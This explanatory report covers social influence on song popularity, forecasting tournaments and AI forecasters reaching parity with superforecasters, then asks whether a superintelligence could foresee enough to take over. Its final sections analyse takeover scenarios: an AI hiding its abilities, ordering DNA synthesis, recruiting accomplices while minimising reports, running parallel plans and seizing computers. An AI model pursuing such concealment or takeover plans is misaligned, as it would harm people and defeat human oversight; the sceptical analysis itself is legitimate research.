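Whoever designs the list can influence which songs become hits, so they do not need to know in advance which ones will. In the Music Lab worlds that listed songs in random order, visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song at the time and about a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. Sorting the list by popularity changed these figures to almost 50% and about 5%. Popularity made no difference to what visitors listened to when they saw no download counts.

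Suppose 20% of the people who hear song A download it, and 40% of those who hear song B do. If the designer put A at the top of the list and B in the middle, then with the figures for the sorted list, A would get 10 downloads from every 100 visitors and B would get only 2, even though B is the more appealing song.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested whether a false ranking could change which songs became popular, in an experiment with 12,207 people. After the songs had built up real download counts, the researchers inverted the ranking in some worlds, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. They then let the counts change normally. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the best songs recovered over time. Visitors to the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall.

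*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* gives a theoretical explanation for such recoveries. If enough people resist the majority and choose what they think is best, each of them makes it easier for the next person to do the same. The better option may then rise from a small minority into the lead. Whether this happens depends on how many people resist and whether they come across the better option.

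Salganik and Watts inverted the ranking once, but a platform can adjust its list every minute and keep a song at the top regardless of how many people download it. It could probably make a hit out of any song that a fair number of listeners like. It would have more trouble with a song that almost everyone dislikes, because the list affects what people hear much more than what they enjoy. Promoting weak songs would also drive some listeners to services whose lists the platform doesn't control.

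## Forecasting tournaments on world events

An election happens only once, so its result alone cannot show whether a 70% forecast was good. Forecasting tournaments ask the same people many questions with definite answers, such as whether a government will fall by the end of June, and score all their forecasts together. Over enough questions, luck largely averages out and differences in skill appear. Tournaments can therefore test whether more skilled forecasters can predict events further ahead.

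### Scoring a probability

Most tournaments score forecasts with some version of a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone with perfect foresight would score 0, and someone who always says 50% would score 0.25.

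A good score requires two different abilities. To separate them, group the questions by the forecast they received. Let $w_k$ be the share of questions in group $k$, $f_k$ the forecast for that group, $o_k$ the share of its events that happened, and $o$ the share that happened overall. The average Brier score is then

$$B = \sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (o_k - o)^2 \;+\; o(1-o).$$

The first term measures calibration, or whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. The second measures resolution, or how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. The last depends only on the questions.

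Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions. She says 90% for 20 of them, and 16 of those events happen. She says 10% for the other 80, and 16 of those happen. Her calibration term is 0.01, because each group is ten percentage points off. Her resolution term is 0.058 and the uncertainty term is 0.218, so her Brier score is 0.17. If she corrected her overconfidence by saying 80% and 20% instead, she would score 0.16. To do better, she would have to separate likely events from unlikely ones more accurately, which takes better evidence or better reasoning about it.

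### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known early test of political experts. From the 1980s he collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they barely beat someone who gave every outcome equal odds, and did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They beat chance most easily on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell close to chance three to five years ahead.

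In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports over 9,000 participants and 600 questions. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project trained its volunteers in probability, put some of them into teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters.

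Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary participants could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a fivefold longer horizon, whereas measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately extends a useful weather forecast only from about ten days to fifteen. Ordinary participants must have been far from the limit, but this doesn't show that another improvement of the same size would multiply the horizon by five again.

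In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts that looked much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would move, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these slow-changing subjects to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

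These results show that some political questions stay partly predictable for decades, but mostly because things usually stay the same. A forecaster who gives a country a 2% chance of building a bomb scores 0.0004 if it doesn't build one, and many countries never come close. Such a forecast takes some knowledge of the country, but it is closer to a statistical estimate than to foreseeing events.

Specialist knowledge may matter less than it seems over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 on topics such as AI, climate change and pandemics. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well overall.

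### AI systems draw level

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which continually tests AI systems on questions about events that have not happened yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the institute generates the other half from databases, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the early Brier scores as 0.096 for superforecasters, about 0.121 for the general public and about 0.122 for the best language models, even when the models could see the crowd's forecast on market questions.

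By July 2026, the best AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI victory.

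The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also accepts that the method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

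The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fresher comparison. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their records, answer the same live questions as the ten best AI systems, or bots. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts and scores each yes-or-no question by

$$100 \ln\frac{q_{\text{bots}}}{q_{\text{Pros}}},$$

where each $q$ is the probability that team gave to what actually happened. The score is negative when the Pros do better. The table uses results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its last column turns each average into an example.

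| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent chance the bots gave an outcome that the Pros put at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 49.9% |

The differences in the last two seasons could easily be due to chance. In the spring, Metaculus compared the teams on only 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of them, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. Nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. This happened faster than Metaculus (2026) had expected. In February, it projected that AI models would overtake the Pros in mid-2027, although that projection was for models using a standard prompt, not the best bots.

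Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, as Hindustan Times reported, and other AIs came second and fifth. A win in a field that large depends partly on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such tournaments more like exhibitions than strict contests. It also notes that top human forecasters now use AI for research, so their results do not reflect human skill alone.

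### Why the systems improved

Better language models account for much of the progress. The ten best bots whose makers answered Metaculus's spring survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

The software around the model has also become more important. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that searched the news and ran one prompt several times came second out of 96. A year later, the best bot of that kind came 18th out of 173. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards anything irrelevant or outdated, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

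Combining forecasts helps only when the extra forecasters are good. In the spring, teams of two to ten of the best bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros.

Much of the rest comes from reading more. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. Mantic, a British company, gives its system paywalled data. Information like this can lower the irreducible error. But anyone with enough time could have read the newsletters, so the system's advantage there was speed.

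### Old answers, near deadlines and borrowed prices

Developers improve their systems by testing them on past questions, which is much quicker than waiting for new events. But the answers can leak in, either from the model's memory, as in the tests on economic data, or from a search tool that returns an article written after the event or a page updated since then. Results from live tournaments are therefore more trustworthy than scores on past questions.

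Live tournaments are limited in a different way, because most of their questions have near deadlines. The questions in Metaculus's spring season were about events between January and May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. These results don't show whether AI systems could match the superforecasters' accuracy 300 days ahead, let alone forecast five years ahead.

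Most tournament questions also don't ask what would follow from a choice, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

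Copying is a more serious problem for ForecastBench's market questions, because forecasters can see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined 423,396 forecasts on these questions. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. This test is harsh on some of them because it uses the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the price they were shown. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than if they had submitted the older price unchanged.

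ForecastBench has also run the same basic models with and without the market price. Without the price, the models did little better than always forecasting 50%. Seeing it improved their forecasts greatly, but they still did worse than the price itself. In a test on 400 past questions, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports that only its own system significantly beat a baseline that used the crowd's estimate or past frequencies, without a language model.

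Some developers have beaten the market with real money. One, from Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and FutureSearch's system gained 6% on $100,000 over the summer. These gains suggest that a few systems provide information not already reflected in market prices, but journalists rarely hear about bots that lose money.

### Looking for a ceiling

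If forecasters were close to a limit set by chance, better systems would gain less and less, and the leading scores would bunch together. The table gives difficulty-adjusted scores on ForecastBench's market questions, converted from Dominus's figures to the August 2026 scale.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.250 |
| Market price shown to forecasters | 0.085 |
| Best AI system in April 2026 | 0.079 |
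| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system, May 2026 | 0.055 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 |

The best AI score improved by 0.024 in four months and is now 0.055 away from perfect. Progress at that pace would bring perfect foresight within a year, so it must slow down, but the scores don't show at what level. Most of the gain so far came from catching up with people, who had already scored 0.060. Cassi's lead over them is only 0.005, well within the margin of error.

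The gap to perfection cannot settle the matter, because it mixes chance with missing skill. If an event has a true chance $p$, given the available information, and the forecaster says $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first part is the irreducible error and the second is the model error. Suppose that, given the best possible use of public information, half the questions have a 3% chance of a "yes" and the other half a 10% chance. A forecaster who gave exactly those probabilities would score 0.060, the same as the superforecasters. The superforecasters would then have nothing left to learn from public sources, and Cassi's lead would be due to luck.

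Suppose governments and companies have already settled every one of these questions in private. Someone who had read their papers would score almost 0. The superforecasters would have the same record as if the questions were still open. They would score 0.060 and be well calibrated, because events they put at 10% would still happen 10% of the time.

Tournament scores can show that a forecaster had room to improve, when someone else does better, but they cannot prove that the best forecaster has reached the limit. Agreement among the top forecasters is also weak evidence of a limit, as it was in the Fragile Families Challenge, because they read the same news and see the same prices.

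Some evidence suggests that language models have not yet used all the available information. An unreviewed preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that newer and larger models added no more information to the market price than older ones. In the one round with human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. If that result holds up, chance in the events does not explain the models' lack of progress on this measure, because people added more information on the same questions.

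The most direct test is to keep the information fixed and add only computation. Metaculus came close to this in the spring by running eight pairs of bots that differed only in how long the model reasoned before answering. The longer-reasoning bot did better in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, the gain was roughly equivalent to assigning a probability of 53.5% instead of 50% to what happened. So these simple bots still had model error that more reasoning could remove. Metaculus did not run the same test on the tournament's best bots, which had already matched the Pros.

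## A plan that depends on foreseeing other people's moves

Each tournament question covers one event. Someone who plans to act through other people has to forecast a series of events, each of which depends on the one before. An extreme example is a story that circulates among people who work on AI safety. An AI that its makers keep isolated from the world says something to one of them. The words slightly change that person's tone of voice when they speak to the next person they meet, which sets off a sequence of events that no human could understand. By the end, the AI has tiny factories that can kill everyone.

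AI Impacts tells the story to criticise it. Its researchers admit in a note that they had never found a written version and relied on how people tell it in conversation.

### What the published scenarios claim

The best-known written scenarios require much less foresight. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it is strong enough to act openly. One of its "superpowers", strategising, is the ability to plan for distant goals, but the plan he describes should still work if some events turn out differently than the AI expects. The AI can also hack computers, persuade people, invent technology and earn money, so it does not have to rely on foresight alone.

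Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, sketched a faster route in 2008. An AI learns to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the products, which assemble into the first of a series of increasingly capable tiny machines. Most of the difficulty is chemistry. The AI has to foresee that a courier will deliver a parcel and that someone will follow instructions. If the first person refuses, it can try another.

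Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in the same year, which a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quotes against him. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame. Even if this is true, finding laws from very little data would not supply the initial conditions for a forecast.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that many pessimists expect a superintelligence to predict battles perfectly and steer elections. The reviewer doubts that anyone, however clever, could do this, because large social systems are too complex. He also objects to the book's repeated comparisons with chess. A chess player can see every piece and knows every legal move, but a general or a candidate lacks such complete information.

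### Chaos along the chain

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the general argument against the story. They argue that even a system with unlimited cognitive ability, if it still has to obey the laws of physics, might not do much better than people at some tasks. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that no one can do it well, however intelligent they are.

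They put many forecasts of chaotic systems in the hard group, because small errors grow fast. Statistical forecasts may fail too, because some chaotic systems can settle into any of several patterns depending on how they start, and in others the long-run statistics drift unpredictably.

This is a strong objection to the story about the tone of voice. If the sequence lasts more than a few weeks, it will include weather the AI could not have foreseen, and people who stay at home because of rain will meet different people than they otherwise would. The AI would have to allow for every such change in advance, because in the story it speaks only once.

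Heninger and Johnson do not claim this settles many other questions. AI Impacts notes that many people's worries about AI do not depend on the story. It also lists weaknesses of arguments from chaos: most systems that people care about have too many variables for anyone to prove that they are chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, and a controller can sometimes choose which pattern a chaotic system follows.

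Researchers who expect very capable AI now accept that it would have limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms groups of tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. They still describe it as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because its knowledge would be incomplete and its measurements imprecise. It also could not speed up experiments on societies and economies, which run in real time, unless it could simulate them accurately enough. But Genewein and colleagues caution that we can rarely tell from such general limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

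In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies the point to AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He writes that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and might face "intractable prediction problems in chaotic or agentic domains" (agentic domains are those full of other decision-makers). He warns that people sometimes assume self-improvement would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then model the result as if it were omniscient. Neither work calculates how far ahead such a system could forecast anything in particular.

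### Twenty steps

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of working if the earlier ones did. The chance that they all work is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Now suppose the planner can try any failed step once more, with the same odds. Each step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, and the whole plan works 95% of the time. In general, a plan of $n$ steps with $k$ attempts at each succeeds with probability

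$$\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)^n,$$

where $p$ is the chance that one attempt works.

| Attempts allowed at each of 20 steps | Plan succeeds if an attempt works 95% of the time | Plan succeeds if an attempt works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1% |
| 2 | 95% | 44% |
| 3 | more than 99% | 85% |

A planner with good forecasts and one attempt at each step does worse than a planner with mediocre forecasts and two attempts. To match the second planner's 95% chance of completing the plan, the first would need a 99.7% chance of success at every step.

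Retrying helps only if the planner notices the failure, has time to try again, and has not given the plan away. If half of all failures at the 95% level expose the planner and end the plan, the chance of success with one retry is 59%. It is also 59% if half of the failures come from a mistake in the planner's understanding that would make the second attempt fail too. The AI in the story gets no second attempts, and 95% is a generous estimate of how often it could predict a stranger's reaction to a tone of voice.

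### Short forecasts, often revised

Retrying is one way of adapting to events, and economists have studied how far adaptation can replace foresight. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, model a planner who keeps adjusting to a changing environment and whose forecasts vary in accuracy depending on how far ahead they are. They find that short-range accuracy is often worth more than long-range accuracy. This can hold even if adjusting is expensive, the planner cares a lot about the distant future, and that future is very uncertain.

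A simple case shows why. Suppose demand for a firm's product rises or falls at random each month, typically by one unit, and the firm's loss is the square of the gap between its capacity and demand. A firm that sets its capacity once, at the start of the year, has an average expected loss of

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+12}{12} = 6.5$$

a month, because the uncertainty builds up. A firm that resets its capacity every month to match last month's demand makes no forecast at all, and its expected loss is 1. Now give the first firm superhuman foresight that removes 80% of its expected loss in every month of the year. Its loss falls to 1.3, so it still does worse than the firm that merely keeps up. The first firm does better only if changing capacity costs the second firm more than 0.3 a month.

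Some decisions cannot be changed once made. The American Economic Association gives the example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot switch if the weather turns out badly. An AI hiding its intentions would face at least one such decision when it first acted openly, because it could not go back to hiding. It would need a reliable forecast of how people would respond in the following days or weeks. Before acting openly, it could revise its plans freely and wait for a good moment instead of predicting one years ahead.

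### An AI chief executive

People would also adapt, and they would have AI systems to help them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that discussions of AI takeover make the wrong comparison, because an AI with long-term goals would have to defeat future people equipped with powerful AI tools that have only short-term goals. They imagine a firm run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

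They define a short-term goal as one whose result people can judge on its own, such as designing a bridge, writing a program, or choosing shares for next week. Long-term goals include raising a company's value over the next decade and taking over the world. They accept that AI will far surpass people at many short-term tasks. But they think extra intelligence helps less and less as the goal becomes more distant, because beyond some point even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.

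Barak and Edelman also doubt that an AI's long-term strategies would be like its moves in chess. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has checked an enormous number of replies, and there may be no shorter explanation of why the move is good. A company that followed advice of this kind would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman expect such elaborate plans to be of little use anyway, because there is so much chance in the world.

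Their argument from the way AI systems learn has held up only in part. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, it has a 36% chance of reaching the reward in a 20-step task and a 0.6% chance in a 100-step task. Long tasks therefore teach it little. In 2022 Barak and Edelman thought that reinforcement learning (training by reward) had achieved very little outside games and similar settings. Ord now credits it with much of the recent progress in AI, where the training process can verify the answer. But he thinks progress may stall where the answer can't be verified, and a ten-year strategy is hard to verify in less than ten years.

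### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about people, drawn from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues. It gives the average scores of Swedish men in different occupations on tests they took when they entered the army. Barak and Edelman regard mayors, members of parliament and chief executives as the people whose decisions reach furthest in time or affect the most people.

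| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the average man |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
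| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

The chief executives of large companies scored lower than doctors but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average. They doubt that companies could do much better by hiring cleverer chief executives, because companies paying those salaries already have every reason to look for them.

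The scores don't support a conclusion that strong. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so nobody can score more than two standard deviations above the average. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, even though the heads of large companies make decisions that affect more people. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, while voters and company boards don't choose people that way, so the differences may reflect how people enter each job more than what the job demands.

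AI Impacts offers another explanation. If companies have to choose between intelligence and some other quality that leaders need, such as charisma, the most successful leaders will not be the most intelligent people, even though intelligence helps them. It also disputes the claim that long-range decisions need less skill, because working out good rules of thumb for an unpredictable system is difficult. Each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, but may still be worth having.

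AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Readers raised other objections to Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. One pointed out that an AI would need to find only a single long-range strategy that worked, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns is not enough to rule this out. Another, on the Alignment Forum, replied that the essay dealt with only one way of losing control. An AI that acquired a long-term goal by accident might perform well in training to keep its developers from changing that goal, whether or not long-range planning made it useful.

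### Out-predicting a rival

The dispute over pinball did not settle how close people are to the limits that chaos sets on prediction. It would be odd to think they are already close while expecting science to keep making progress.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, reviews studies of human experts. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will best serve one's goals. Experts do this mainly by recognising patterns. Sotala describes a fire officer who ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and hardly affected by water. The floor collapsed just after they left, because the real fire was in a basement he did not know about. In unfamiliar situations, experts simulate in their heads what might happen next. Sotala argues that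 AI could be much better than people at both pattern recognition and simulation, though prediction has real limits.

People become experts only if they find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of occupations in which experience does and does not produce good judgement. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots do well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers do badly. Most of the weak group have to foresee what other people will do. Human behaviour may be unpredictable, or they may see too few clear results to learn from. A superintelligence could make up for too few results by studying far more cases than any analyst sees in a career, but it would still have to wait ten years for the results of a ten-year plan.

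A planner in a contest only has to forecast better than its opponents. Suppose two armies each need three days to move, and errors in their weather forecasts double every day. One army can forecast two days ahead. The other starts with measurements eight times as accurate, which adds three days, so it can forecast five days ahead. Only the second army can choose its position knowing what the weather will be when it arrives, even though neither can forecast next month's weather.

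Unlike the weather, a human opponent can deliberately act at random to avoid being predicted. Suppose an attacker must take one of two roads, and a defender with far better judgement can block only one. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose, the defender will block the right road half the time, however intelligent it is. If getting through on the northern road is worth twice as much as on the southern one, the attacker should roll a die and take the northern road with a probability of one third. Blocking the north then leaves a two-thirds chance of a gain of 1, and blocking the south leaves a one-third chance of a gain of 2, so the attacker gains 2/3 on average either way. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every contest with two sides, opposite interests and a finite list of moves, each side has a strategy, which may involve choosing at random, that guarantees at least a certain average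 result whatever the opponent does.

The protection lasts only while both sides have the same list of moves. A superintelligence might do something the attacker had not thought of, such as disabling the vehicles. It might also start with too little to win. Ord notes that an optimal reasoner could still lose an unbalanced game, just as a perfect chess player with only a king cannot beat a competent opponent who has a queen.

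### Power that needs little foresight

Strategising is the only ability on Bostrom's list that depends directly on long-range forecasts. The others could make an AI powerful even if it predicted world events no better than the best human forecasters.

A planner that can correct its plan quickly needs less foresight. If the errors in a plan double every day, they grow 128-fold between weekly corrections but only 3% between hourly ones. A planner that makes hourly corrections can work with a forecast that holds for a few hours, though it still has to wait for deliveries, elections and other people's replies.

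An AI with many copies could also pursue several plans at once. If five independent plans each had a 36% chance of working, like the 20-step plan without retries, the chance that at least one worked would be 89%. The plans would be independent only if the failure of one did not alert people to the others. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and more efficient software, has grown about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, the effective compute that runs one copy of an AI today could grow enough to run more copies than there are people. The researchers stress that the estimate is uncertain and that each copy of a more advanced system may need much more compute.

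Heninger and Johnson argue that if the brain is chaotic, an AI could not reliably choose the right words to persuade someone by simulating that person's brain. This is a better reason for scepticism about persuasion than Barak and Edelman's, which is that anyone who has tried to talk a dog into giving up a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence can achieve. Adults who read and argue are easier to reach than dogs, so the comparison proves little.

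An AI may not care which person it persuades, though. Suppose it needs one accomplice, and each person it approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing. If it approaches 300 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 95%, and it doesn't need to forecast who that will be. But approaching more people also makes it more likely to be reported. If each person who refuses has a 1% chance of reporting the approach to the authorities, the chance of at least one report is also 95%. An AI that could pick out likely accomplices would have to approach fewer people, so even modest forecasts about individuals would help it stay hidden.

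A plan based on technical skill depends on systems that are much more predictable than people. An attacker can often test an attack on a copy of the target's software until it works, which brings that step's chance of success close to 100%. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that AI agents found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that would let an ordinary user gain greater control of a computer. The agents also drafted repairs. Barak and Edelman see hacking and invention as engineers' work, and argue that a system that excelled at them would not necessarily lead a company or a country. But it would not need to lead a company to seize control of the computers the company depends on.

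AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has a reason to make its surroundings less chaotic, because planning is easier in a predictable world. Planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. An AI that already controlled a factory or a network could redesign it to behave predictably, and would then need less foresight to run it.

Defenders can use technical skill too. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of software meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of attack on it. Barak and Edelman expect AI tools to make such proofs much more common. They think this kind of prevention has received too little research compared with giving AI systems the right goals, and they point out that it would also stop human criminals.
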